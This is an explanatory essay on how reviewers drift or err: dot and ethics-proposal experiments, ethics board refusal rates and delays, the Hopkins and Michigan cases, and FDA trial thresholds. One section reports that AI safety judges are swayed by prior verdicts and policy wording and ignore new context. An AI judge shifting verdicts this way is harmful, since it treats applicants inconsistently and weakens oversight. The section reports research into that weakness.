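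A review board's success could make it stricter. Applicants learn what the board refuses and stop submitting it, so the remaining proposals are better. If the board then refuses the worst of these, as it once refused the truly bad ones, applicants will stop submitting those too, and the standard can rise again. Nobody has shown that this happens on a real board, but it could happen without any bad motive, and members would find it hard to notice.

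### Warnings, instructions and payment

Levari and colleagues tested how persistent the drift is in five studies with coloured dots. Students judged whether each dot was blue, and the colours ranged from very purple to very blue. In the basic version, with 21 students and 1,000 dots, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As it fell, the students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

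The drift still appeared when students were told that blue dots would become less common. In another study, with 91 students, some were asked to answer the same way if they saw the same dot again, and others were given that instruction plus the chance of a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent people. Both groups still drifted, though the payment helped somewhat. The coefficient for drift was 22.0 with no special instructions, 27.8 with the instruction alone, and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. Ten dollars is a small prize, and a reviewer with more at stake might do better. But the results suggest that reminding a board to be consistent won't be enough.

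A sudden drop in blue dots had much the same effect as a gradual one. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, from 6% to 50%, students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. If reviewers behave the same way, a board that starts to receive many more bad proposals will become more lenient towards the doubtful ones, just when leniency is riskier.

### How far the experiment carries

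The students' task was a poor model of an ethics board's work. The proposals averaged 25 words, while a real application can run to dozens of pages. The students had no colleagues to argue with or researcher to question, and they never learned whether their decisions were right.

People may drift less when they take longer to judge. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* that students spent about five seconds on each proposal, and that the drift was weaker in the ethics task than in the much faster dot task. They repeated the ethics task with 60 adults averaging 22 years old and 60 averaging 70. The younger group drifted clearly (coefficient 1.19, standard error 0.22). The older group's drift was small and not statistically significant (0.21, standard error 0.14), and the difference between the groups was significant. The older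 adults took about 2.4 seconds longer per proposal. They may have drifted less because they thought harder, or because older people tend to repeat their earlier answers, as a model of the dot task suggested. Board members deliberate for far longer than either group, so the effect on them could be much smaller.

The experiment also can't show which of a student's verdicts was mistaken. A real board could reasonably refuse the itching plant at any time. The students' error was applying different standards to similar proposals, and a drift towards refusal might even have corrected an early standard that was too loose.

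### Feedback can reverse the drift

Researchers who study rare targets had long reported the opposite effect. People searching simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives miss far more of them when 2% of the bags contain one than when half do. In these studies, people became more willing to say that nothing was there when targets were rare, and a safety reviewer who behaved this way would approve too much.

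Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback helps explain the contradiction. People recruited online judged whether dots were blue or purple in two rounds of 600, one with feedback after every answer and one without. In each round, half of the first 200 dots were blue, and then only a tenth were. Without feedback, the 51 people in the analysis called more borderline dots blue once blue became rare, as in the 2018 experiments. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue and sometimes missed even very blue ones.

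The researchers suggest that people monitor both how often they say "blue" and what kinds of mistakes they make. Without feedback, they notice they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become careless and start saying it more. With feedback, they see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and say it less. An ethics board that has approved thirty studies in a row may similarly suspect it has become careless and look harder for something to object to.

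A second experiment, with 48 people, used rounded and bumpy shapes. Those who started without feedback drifted, but those who had feedback in the first round did not drift in the second. Training with correct answers may therefore protect people for a while afterwards. In the dot experiment, though, people drifted in the round without feedback whether that round came first or second. In a fingerprint-matching study that Lyu and colleagues cite, people without feedback did not shift in either direction, so missing feedback does not always lead to drift.

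Real reviewers usually hear about their false approvals but not their false rejections. In the experiments, feedback about false alarms, the equivalent of false rejections, seems to have been what made people less strict. Without it, reviewers may drift toward refusal, as the theory of blame also predicts, but this is an extrapolation because Lyu and colleagues did not test one-sided feedback. They propose slipping cases with known answers into experts' ordinary work so that the experts can learn about both kinds of mistake.

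### Replications

The evidence for the drift is mixed outside the original laboratory. In 2022 a team led by Sean Devine reported the same effect in young women's judgements of body size: as thin bodies became more common on the screen, the women called more in-between bodies overweight. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats published psychology experiments, repeated that study in 2024 with 201 participants, down from 419. The coefficient was 0.53, with a 95% interval from −0.38 to 1.43, compared with 3.85 in the original.

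The project's own report says that this may not be strong evidence against the effect, because the design rarely showed women the bodies they were least sure about. Transparent Replications (2024) also published a reply in which Devine and two co-authors agreed, and added that the effect was significant when they pooled the two samples. The pooled result is a weak defence, since two-thirds of the participants came from the original study. The replication's whole interval also lies below the original's, which ran from 3.10 to 4.61. A real but much smaller effect would fit both results better than the original estimate does.

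In March 2026 Lukas Röseler also reported a failed replication of the first dot study, on a page of FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a public call for replications. He had reproduced the study's results from its original data, but a student he supervised had failed to replicate them with online participants. Online recruitment can't be the whole explanation for the failure, because Lyu and colleagues found the drift in people they recruited online.

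People may judge a borderline case by where it falls among the cases they have seen lately, so seeing more extreme cases could stop the drift. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes a later study in which Levari showed people more extreme examples of the rare category as it became rarer, and the drift shrank or vanished. A board might get the same protection by rereading a few seriously unethical proposals from time to time, though none of these researchers tried it with a board.

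### AI systems as judges

AI models now review computer code and moderate online comments, so their habits as judges matter too. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier verdicts affect its next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or a comment was appropriate. Each model judged each item both in a fresh conversation and after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

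The models tended to repeat their earlier verdicts. Those verdicts moved the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and more on items that the model was unsure about. A run of "no" had about one and a half times the effect of a run of "yes", and even a balanced history made "no" more likely. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. The average effect is small, and it would nearly disappear if the 7% of answers that Temkit couldn't classify had all run counter to the pattern. But a doubtful application that reaches an AI reviewer after a run of refusals is probably at a slight disadvantage, and a weak one that follows a run of approvals gets some help. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for every item, which is easy to do.

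The students became stricter after seeing mostly good proposals, whereas the AI models became stricter after refusing a lot. Albrecht and Spektor also found no human-like drift in a very small neural network that learned to sort numbers into two categories. When one category became rare, the network missed 39% of its members and almost never put other numbers in it. The network had learned from examples with correct answers, so it resembles the people who received feedback in Lyu's experiment.

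Instructions have a much larger effect on AI judges than the order of cases. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that when researchers gave four models a more lenient version of a safety rule, each model changed between 32% and 70.5% of its verdicts, nearly all in the intended direction, from "unsafe" to "safe". Because models differ this much in how far they move, an organisation that replaces its AI reviewer with another model may shift its threshold without editing its policy.

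New facts about a case seem to matter less to AI judges than the rule they apply. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested such judges by giving them extra context about the items they were judging, and most kept the same verdict on a large majority of items. An applicant can sometimes persuade a doubtful human board by explaining, but would have more success with a judge like this by getting the rule changed.

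### Tests on real boards

The experiments described so far did not use sitting members of ethics boards, but Wao and colleagues (2014) did in *Uncertainty about effects is a key factor influencing institutional review boards' approval of clinical studies*. They described hypothetical clinical studies to board members and asked whether they would approve them. The members' decisions depended heavily on how uncertain the treatment's effects were. It is sensible to consider this, because most ethicists think a randomised trial is fair only when experts don't already know which treatment is better.

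A vignette experiment like this one can isolate a cause, because researchers change one detail of a description at random and see whether approvals change. But members answer alone about a study that nobody will run, so they don't face the public blame that the incentive theory relies on, and no worried colleague can persuade them in a meeting. The method is therefore better for learning what members care about than for measuring how often boards refuse.

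For *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982), Goldman and Katz sent three medical research protocols, each with deliberate flaws and an incomplete consent form, to 32 boards at major American universities, and 22 took part. The boards applied ethical, scientific and consent standards very inconsistently. Differences between the proposals can't explain this, because every board received the same documents. When two boards disagree about the same protocol, at least one is wrong, so researchers can detect errors this way without deciding what the right answer was.

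But all three protocols were flawed, so a board that refused everything would have got a perfect score. The test could not detect false rejections. The ten boards that didn't take part may also have differed from those that did.

In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested three commercial ethics boards without telling them. Its investigators invented a medical device company and a gel for surgeons to put into patients' abdomens after an operation, then sent the boards a study plan with serious safety problems. Two boards rejected it, but the third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it, which would have let real researchers begin recruiting patients. Coast closed soon after Congress publicised the test. The investigators also registered a made-up ethics board with the federal health department.

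This design is strong because the test was secret, so the boards handled the application as they would any other. Coast's approval proves that a board could wrongly approve a dangerous study, and it fits the prediction that boards paid by applicants may be too lenient. It doesn't show how common the problem was, because with one approval out of three, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 91%. GAO also didn't send the study to any university boards, so the test can't show that commercial boards are worse. Nor does it show that fees caused the mistake, since a careless board can make the same one without thinking about fees.

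Like Goldman and Katz, GAO sent no acceptable study alongside the bad one. The two boards that refused the gel may have exercised good judgement, or they may refuse nearly everything unfamiliar. An investigator could have found out by also sending each board a harmless study presented the same way.

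## Research ethics boards: what their records show

Critics mostly say that ethics boards are too cautious, although in tests several real boards approved flawed studies. Boards' own records provide evidence on part of this criticism, because many boards count their refusals, the changes they ask for and the days they take.

### Boards refuse very few studies

Britain has good national figures because one public body, the Health Research Authority, oversees the committees that review health research. Its *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026) reports that the committees gave a final opinion on 3,990 studies in 2025. Its *Public involvement data analysis report 2025* counts 3,801 favourable opinions that year, so about 5% of the studies did not get one. The two totals may not cover exactly the same studies.

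Refusal rates are even lower in smaller sets of records. The figures below come from the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, which summarises earlier research, and from *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees*, *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* and *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*.

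| Boards | Studies | Refused | Drew comments or requests for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American teaching hospital, published 1984 | 168 | 0 | 72% |
| 25 French committees, 1994 | 1,143 | 1.4% | 69% of those approved |
| One Italian committee, 2014–2018 | 822 | 2.4% | 45.5% |
| One Kyrgyz committee, 2018–2022 | 138 | 0 | 45% |

Some boards refuse far more proposals than others. According to *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review*, one board did not approve 56 (26%) of the 215 proposals it decided over five years. It turned down researchers from its own organisation more often than outsiders.

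Low refusal rates rule out a de facto ban in which boards refuse most studies outright, though a board could still block one rare type of study without changing its overall rate much. Researchers may also abandon a study that no board has formally refused, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that a board is lenient. The French committees refused 16 protocols, but researchers withdrew another 48 before approval. The American hospital's board refused no studies but deferred 13. Researchers resubmitted nine of those and got approval, but dropped the other four.

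### Boards change a great many

American boards seem to have become much more likely to ask for changes. In 1969, 34% of the biomedical boards in a survey of 300 had never changed or rejected a project, according to the National Academies. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects (1978), which Congress created to study research ethics, published a survey of 61 institutions showing that boards had changed or requested more information on about half of the proposals from 1974 and 1975. A later study for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, found that boards approved fewer than 20% of proposals as submitted, according to the AAUP, the American professors' association. The surveys used different questions, so the trend is only approximate.

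The Italian committee asked for revisions to 21% of its studies in 2014 and 57.5% in 2018. It refused none in either year, so its refusal rate alone would not show the increase in revision requests.

The changes that boards ask for are worth the trouble if they protect people. In the 1970s survey, boards asked for changes to consent, usually to the wording of the form, in a quarter of projects. They changed the scientific design, the choice of participants, the risks or the confidentiality arrangements in only 3% to 4% of projects each. The survey team compared consent forms from before and after review and found no significant difference in readability or completeness, even among the forms that boards had changed. Only 18% of the forms fully or nearly covered six basic points, such as the study's purpose and its risks.

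Boards spent much of their effort on paperwork that did not improve by these measures. The measures are crude, since a form can gain an important warning without becoming more readable. The average board reviewed 43 proposals a year, so it would have changed the risks in only one or two of them, but even one such change might have mattered enough to justify a lot of wasted editing.

### How long approval takes

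American boards review studies in three ways. The full board meets to discuss riskier studies, one or a few members handle *expedited* reviews of studies with minimal risk, and *exempt* studies need only a check that most of the rules don't apply to them.

The mean review time was 112 days for 277 protocols at ten large boards run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. For the same type of review, the slowest board took about 100 days longer than the fastest. Few boards came near the 60-day goal that an expert panel had set.

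Many universities now report shorter review times. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) gives medians for the third quarter of 2026, and Mount Sinai's *Q3 July to September 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025) gives medians for a large New York medical school. Indiana University publishes the median for accredited American programmes.

| Median days to approval | Full board | Expedited | Exempt |
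|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University, third quarter of 2026 | 22 | 5 | 7 |
| Mount Sinai, third quarter of 2025 | 60 | 36 | – |
| Accredited programmes, 2022 data | 42 | 18 | 10 |

A median doesn't show how long the slowest reviews took. Half of Boston's expedited reviews took five days or less, but one took 108. Review times can also change quickly. The University of Michigan's board for health and behavioural research took a median of 18 days to complete expedited reviews in the 2024 financial year and 33 days in the next (University of Michigan, 2026).

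Researchers cause some of the delay themselves. One of Boston's expedited studies spent 101 days with its own researchers. A Columbia University team examined 33 studies that had each needed at least two full-board reviews before approval in 2019. The team traced most of the delay to researchers who had not described their plans properly, according to Relias Media's *Quality Improvement Project Reveals Reasons for Long IRB Approval Process*. But some reviewers raised problems in the second or third round that they had missed in the first.

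Ethics approval is not always enough for a study to begin. British committees took a median of 29 days to give an opinion on commercially sponsored studies in 2025. The wider approval needed to run studies in the health service in England and Wales took 73 days, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026).

A wait of a few weeks does little harm to most studies. It does more harm to a student with a year to finish a project or a team whose grant has a deadline, and it can do enormous harm if the study would have led to a better treatment for a common fatal disease. A board that reports only its median review time doesn't show these differences.

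### One protocol, 68 hospitals

Elaine Larson, a nursing professor at Columbia, and her colleagues studied how intensive-care nurses' working conditions affect the safety of patients and staff. They surveyed nurses and analysed existing hospital and insurance data, which carries little risk. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports that the same protocol went to 68 hospitals and that approval took from one to 303 days. Fourteen hospitals considered the study exempt, 12 sent it to the full board, and most of the rest gave it expedited review. Application forms ranged from one to 31 pages.

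The expedited reviews took a median of 30 days, five days longer than the full-board reviews. Marjorie Speers, who then headed the body that accredits institutions with ethics boards, suggested that some institutions have too few people doing expedited reviews and that a reviewer working alone may be less confident than a whole board. Either problem could cause delays even if a board isn't strict, so a long delay is weak evidence that reviewers thought a study was dangerous. Larson, who sat on an ethics board, still worried that boards were becoming overcautious because members feared missing something.

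German boards also varied in how long they took to review the same protocol. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes two protocols, one sent to 19 boards and the other to 16. No board objected to either, but the time to a final vote ranged from 0 to 130 days.

A study that needs every one of its sites must wait for the slowest board. If each board has a 10% chance of taking more than 100 days, and delays are independent, such a study with 20 sites has an 88% chance of waiting more than 100 days.

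### Studies that nobody submits

Board records don't include studies that researchers abandoned before applying, so the evidence on deterrence comes from asking researchers. Relias Media's *Schizophrenia researchers less likely to submit studies to IRBs* reports on a survey of 45 schizophrenia researchers and 63 depression researchers by Bernard Fischer, a psychiatrist at the University of Maryland, and a colleague. The survey described ethically difficult studies and asked the researchers whether they would submit them.

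| Hypothetical study | Schizophrenia researchers who would not submit it | Depression researchers who would not submit it |
|---|---|---|
| Research on prisoners | 57% | 22% |
| Standard treatment compared with a placebo | 58% | 31% |
| Low-cost treatment in a developing country, compared with the usual care there | 64% | 27% |

The schizophrenia researchers also submitted only one or two protocols a year, compared with three or four for the depression researchers. Fear of the board explains only part of this apparent deterrence. Among the schizophrenia researchers who would not submit the prisoner study, 23% (about six people) gave the difficulty of getting it past a board as a reason. Most of those who rejected the placebo study thought it was unethical, and ethics review is meant to encourage researchers to hold back studies for that reason.

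The two groups reported similar approval rates and review times from their boards. The schizophrenia researchers may therefore have feared strictness that their boards didn't show. Or their approval rate may have been similar because they didn't submit their most difficult studies. A survey of working researchers also misses anyone who left the field because of its boards, so it could understate the problem.

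A fall in applications may be a warning sign, but it may also have other causes. Between 2018 and 2024, the number of British studies that received a final ethics opinion fell by about a quarter, from 5,276 to 3,869. Median review times barely changed. The Health Research Authority attributes the fall to larger studies spread over many sites and to new rules for student research.

### Johns Hopkins, 2001

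In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, volunteered for an experiment at the Johns Hopkins Asthma and Allergy Center in Baltimore, where she worked. To mimic a mild asthma attack, the researchers asked volunteers to inhale hexamethonium, which interferes with nerve signals to the lungs. Doctors had prescribed the drug for high blood pressure in the 1950s, but the FDA withdrew its approval in 1972 and had never approved an inhaled form.

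Roche was the fourth person in the study to receive the drug. At least one earlier volunteer had developed lasting respiratory symptoms, which the investigator dismissed as a cold. Roche became very ill within a day and died of organ failure within a month. An inquiry found that the researchers had looked for dangers only in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and one current textbook. Other databases and older textbooks warned of serious lung damage, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. The ethics board had approved the study, which makes this a clear false approval.

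That July, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the rules on ethics boards, suspended nearly all federally funded human research at Hopkins's medical institutions. The suspension covered more than 2,000 studies, most of them unrelated to hexamethonium. OHRP complained that the boards had approved most new studies without discussing them individually at a meeting. It lifted the suspension within days, but Hopkins had to review many of the studies again before they could resume.

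Hopkins was one of eight major hospitals and universities where the government suspended or restricted research between 1998 and 2002, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to reform ethics review. *Protecting Subjects*, a 2000 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, counts one on-site investigation by OHRP's predecessor between April 1997 and May 1998 and ten in the following 22 months. Officials knew that other institutions were watching, and the report describes a "sentinel effect" on the rest of the research community.

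Universities responded by hiring full-time compliance staff, which the Institute for Progress blames on inspections that concentrated on whether boards had documented every step. *Common compliance problems* gives that complaint some support. It reviewed 1,120 federal citations against 155 institutions and found that 27% concerned approved consent documents and the consent process, and 25% concerned how boards carried out their first review. Some of those faults were serious, though. At Hopkins, a procedural failure meant that board members did not properly discuss the studies they approved.

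The evidence that boards became more cautious as a result is weaker. It comes mainly from what administrators and researchers remember, because these figures cover inspections and citations, not the boards' decisions before and after. But boards had a clear incentive to be cautious. After one false approval, a whole institution could temporarily lose its federal research money, while no university has faced a similar penalty for refusing a good study.

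### The Michigan checklist, 2007

Six years later, Hopkins was in trouble with OHRP again, this time over a study that saved lives. Peter Pronovost, a Hopkins doctor, and his colleagues wanted to reduce infections from catheters, the thin tubes placed in the large veins of intensive-care patients. They gave more than 100 intensive-care units, nearly all in Michigan, a short checklist of precautions that experts already recommended, such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine. Hospital staff reported their infection rates during the project. Within three months the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero, and the team published the results in December 2006.

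The Hopkins board had decided that the study was exempt from the federal rules because the researchers recorded nothing that could identify a patient. After publication, someone complained anonymously to OHRP. In 2007 OHRP found that the board had been wrong, as *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* explains. It said that boards at all participating hospitals should have reviewed the study, and that the researchers should have obtained consent from both patients and health professionals. The researchers stopped collecting follow-up data.

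The hospitals could still use the checklist, but the researchers could no longer measure whether it kept working. Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, attacked the decision in the *New York Times* that December and wrote that it had also stopped plans to extend the programme to New Jersey and Rhode Island. In February 2008 OHRP announced that the work could continue because the hospitals were now using the checklist only for treatment, so the research rules no longer applied. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent.

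OHRP had a legal argument, since the exemption covers the study of existing records, while this project changed how doctors and nurses worked and then measured the results. But the rule did little for patients here. Many people in intensive care are unconscious, and requiring a relative's consent before doctors washed their own hands would not have made these patients safer. The hospitals could have introduced the same checklist without review if they had not planned to study its effects. Other boards could conclude from the case that exempting even a harmless study was risky.

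### The case against the boards

Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, argues in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that the crackdown made boards protect their institutions in ways that harmed patients. He and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed estimating the deaths caused by delay by multiplying the lives a treatment saves each month by the number of months that review delayed it. By one such estimate, delays to ISIS-2, a large trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988, caused several thousand deaths, according to the Institute for Progress.

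The arithmetic is sound if faster review would have brought the results forward by the same number of months. But ISIS-2 is close to the worst case, because heart attacks are common and the treatments worked very well. Many trials find nothing useful, and delaying one of those does future patients little harm. Some of the review time was also necessary. The estimate shows how much harm a delay can do, but the average harm per study must be far lower.

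Schneider goes further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), arguing that the system does more harm than good and should be abolished. In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), the historian Zachary Schrag argues that officials applied rules designed for medical experiments to interviews and surveys in the social sciences, with little evidence that this research was harming anyone. In the 1970s survey, 49% of social and behavioural researchers and 43% of biomedical researchers agreed at least to some extent that the board made judgements it was not qualified to make.

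The Institute for Progress, a think tank, adds cases from its own interviews. In one, a rare-disease study that used only stored samples waited two and a half years for approval, partly because the university made the researchers work through an employee who wrote applications. The think tank looked for bad cases, so this one is weak evidence of how common such delays are, but it shows that a very low-risk study can be delayed for years without anyone objecting to it.

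### The case for the boards

Defenders of ethics boards start with the Tuskegee study, which began before such review existed. From 1932, researchers in Alabama followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis and withheld treatment while letting them believe they were receiving free medical care. The study lasted 40 years and ended only after a newspaper exposed it in 1972. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* notes that the researchers published updates in medical journals, so the study was not a secret among doctors, but other doctors had not stopped it. In 1974, Congress passed the law that made ethics boards compulsory for much federally funded research.

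The harm that boards have prevented since then is as hard to count as the harm from delay. In the 1970s survey, researchers reported harm to participants in 3% of projects, most of it trivial or temporary. That could mean research was never very dangerous, or that review was working. Telling which is true would require comparing these projects with similar ones that no board had reviewed.

There is better evidence that boards still approve studies they should stop. In 1996 a presidential advisory committee on radiation experiments reported on 125 studies that federal agencies approved and funded in the early 1990s. Its reviewers gave 14% of them one of the two worst ratings for ethical concerns, and all of those studies carried more than minimal risk, according to the National Academies. In Minneapolis, the Hennepin Healthcare board approved studies that compared sedatives, including ketamine,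 in agitated people during medical emergencies without their consent. The hospital suspended the second study in June 2018 after a public outcry, and FDA inspectors later found serious faults, as *The Hennepin Healthcare Forced Ketamine Studies, Excited Delirium, and Police Violence* describes.

Boards also miss scientific flaws, which matter ethically because a badly designed study exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge. Michael Wilkes, a professor of medicine, and his colleagues examined the procedures and guidance of 36 American boards. Only 10% of the materials mentioned controlling for confounders, meaning other factors that could explain a result, and 53% mentioned reducing bias, according to *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* (Kusterbeck, 2025). Boards may check for these things without writing them down, so the figures are better evidence of their instructions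 than of their decisions. The figures are consistent with Goldman and Katz's test, in which many boards approved badly designed studies.

When several American medical centres introduced separate scientific review committees, the median time for ethics review rose from 24 to 30 days, according to *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research*.

Ethics approval does not always protect research participants. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (Besançon and Isenberg, 2026) describes a French research institute that cited a single approval number in more than 248 papers, although the papers covered different groups of people and different countries. Journals have retracted more than 70 of the institute's papers.

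The critics and the defenders could both be right, because a board can be too strict with harmless studies and too lenient with dangerous ones. In the 1970s survey, medical school and hospital boards that handled riskier research made more changes to proposals, but the survey team found no such link in universities. Students in Levari's experiment grew stricter with doubtful proposals when bad ones became rare, and a university board that sees mostly questionnaires could do the same.

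### One board for many sites

The United States has tried to fix the duplication that Larson encountered. The NIH announced in 2016 that most multisite studies it funds must use a single ethics board, and the policy took effect in January 2018, according to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*. A similar requirement in the general federal rules on research with people took effect in January 2020, according to *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*. By March 2023, more than 1,080 institutions had signed a standard agreement that lets one board act for another.

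Early results suggest that central review is faster. In INVESTED, a trial of two flu vaccines in patients with heart disease, sites that used a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 for sites that used their own, according to the Institute for Progress. But the institutions that were ready to hand over their review may have been quicker anyway. Switching also raised their costs at first, and some kept doing parts of the review that the central board was meant to replace.

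People who run the new system also have doubts. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, an account from a network of clinical trials, reports that many research teams were unprepared and that institutions had given too little attention to the cost. It also criticises judging the reform only by its speed, because a board's speed doesn't show how well it protects people.

Commercial boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO. The Institute for Progress wants to let academic researchers choose commercial boards too, so that slow boards lose business. That would give boards a reason to hurry, but it would also strengthen the pressure to please customers. In the 1990s, an official at one large institution said in the NIH's survey that drug companies were threatening to take their money elsewhere if boards did not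 approve their studies.

Having a single board also removes the comparison between boards that first exposed the problem, and the board's mistakes apply at every site.

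## Drug approval: measuring both kinds of error

An ethics board rarely learns how much harm its refusals cause. Researchers know more about drug regulators' mistakes, because trials measure how well drugs work, health statistics show how much harm each disease does, and doctors report side effects after a drug goes on sale. Economists and statisticians have used these data to estimate the harm from false approvals and false rejections in the same units.

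### The usual trial standard

In a typical trial, researchers divide patients at random between the new drug and either a placebo or the existing treatment, then compare the two groups. Some useless drugs will look good by luck, so by convention the test must be strict enough that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. This one-sided figure counts only lucky results in the drug's favour. Researchers then usually recruit enough patients to give the trial about 80% *power*, meaning that a drug with the effect they hope for has an 80% chance of passing. About one in five drugs that work as hoped will therefore fail.

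*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) points out that trial designers borrowed these percentages from other industries, mainly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does far less harm than rejecting a drug that dying patients need. The FDA has usually asked for two successful trials. A useless drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both, but a drug that works as hoped has only a 64% chance.

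### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Montazerhodjat and Lo asked what threshold would do patients the least harm overall. They assumed that a new drug has a 50% chance of having no benefit and some side effects, and a 50% chance of improving the outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect.

They then estimated the harm each error does per patient. For a false rejection, this is the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). They calculated it from American statistics for 2010 by adding a disease's deaths to its years lived with disability, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. In years lived with disability, a year of mild anaemia counts as 0.005 and a year of untreated terminal cancer as 0.519. The severity was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The same calculation for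 the side effects of medical treatment gave 0.07, which they used as the harm of a false approval for every drug.

The trial itself also has a cost. If the drug is useless, the patients who take it suffer its side effects, and if it works, a longer trial delays it for everyone else. Let B and H be the costs per patient of a false rejection and a false approval, N the number of people with the disease, and n the number of patients in each half of the trial. Let α be the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that an effective one fails. Then

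expected cost = ½(αNH + nH) + ½(βNB + γnNB)

The first bracket covers the case where the drug is useless, and the second covers the case where it is effective. The constant γ is 0.00004, so adding one patient to each half of the trial increases the total loss by 0.004% of the loss from rejecting an effective drug.

The last step is to find the trial size and pass mark that make this total as small as possible. For any given size, the best pass mark is to approve when the chance that the drug is useless is below B/(B + H), which for pancreatic cancer is 0.71/0.78, or 91%. A larger trial makes both errors less likely but takes longer, so the best size is the point beyond which the added delay would do more harm than the reduction in errors would prevent.

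| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 98.5% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% | 98.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

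By this measure, the 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases examined and too lenient for five, including breast cancer and chronic kidney disease. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

The difference is easiest to see with 1,000 hypothetical candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer, half of which work. The usual trial, with 80% power, needs 1,005 patients in each arm, so the two trials are almost the same size.

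| Of 1,000 candidate drugs | Usual standard | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drugs rejected | 100 | 6 |
| Useless drugs approved | about 13 | 139 |

With the two kinds of error weighted at 0.71 and 0.07, errors under the usual standard do about five times as much harm as errors under the best threshold. But more than a fifth of the drugs approved under the best threshold would be useless, and doctors and dying patients would have to choose among all the approved drugs.

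The finding for milder diseases depends partly on trial size. For prostate cancer, the method recommends more than twice the usual number of patients, which lets researchers make both errors rarer at once. At the usual size, the same formula gives a threshold of about 6.4%, which is more lenient than 2.5%.

### How far the thresholds depend on the assumptions

The best threshold for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumed share of candidate drugs that work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising this share from 50% to 60% raises the threshold from 27.9% to 51.2%. If only 10% work, their formulas give a threshold of about 4%. They suggest that the FDA could make a better estimate than 50%, because it sees confidential data from the whole industry.

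Their cost of a false rejection is also too high for many drugs. It equals the whole burden of the disease, as if every effective drug were a cure, but the trial is designed to detect a small improvement. If an effective drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best threshold would again be about 4%. The cost of a false approval may be too low, because it leaves out the money spent on useless drugs and the better treatments patients might have tried instead.

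The method therefore gives good reasons to vary the threshold with the disease, but not to adopt one of 27.9%. Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend that a panel of patients, doctors, companies and officials set the weight given to each kind of error, while the FDA still makes the decisions.

### The ratio that a threshold implies

One can also work backwards from a trial's significance threshold and power to calculate how much worse a false approval would have to be than a false rejection for that design to make sense.

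Suppose a trial with a 2.5% threshold and 80% power produces a result that only just passes. The bell curves for the two kinds of drug show that such a result is 4.8 times as likely from an effective drug as from a useless one. If the two were equally likely before the trial, the drug now has a 17% chance of being useless. Reviewers who approve this drug but refuse one with a slightly worse result are acting as if 17% were the right limit. Under the cost rule, they are treating a false approval as 4.8 times as bad as a false rejection.

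A trial with 90% power implies that a false approval is 3 times as harmful as a false rejection, and one with 95% power implies that it is about 1.8 times as harmful. For pancreatic cancer, Montazerhodjat and Lo estimate that a false rejection is about ten times as harmful as a false approval, so the usual standard differs from their estimate by a factor of nearly 50. They conclude that the standard suits only mild diseases.

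But the implied ratio also depends on what share of candidates work. If only one in ten does, a drug that just passes still has a 65% chance of being useless. Reviewers who approve it are acting as if a false rejection were nearly twice as bad as a false approval, which is the opposite of the first conclusion. A critic therefore needs to know that share to infer a regulator's values from its threshold.

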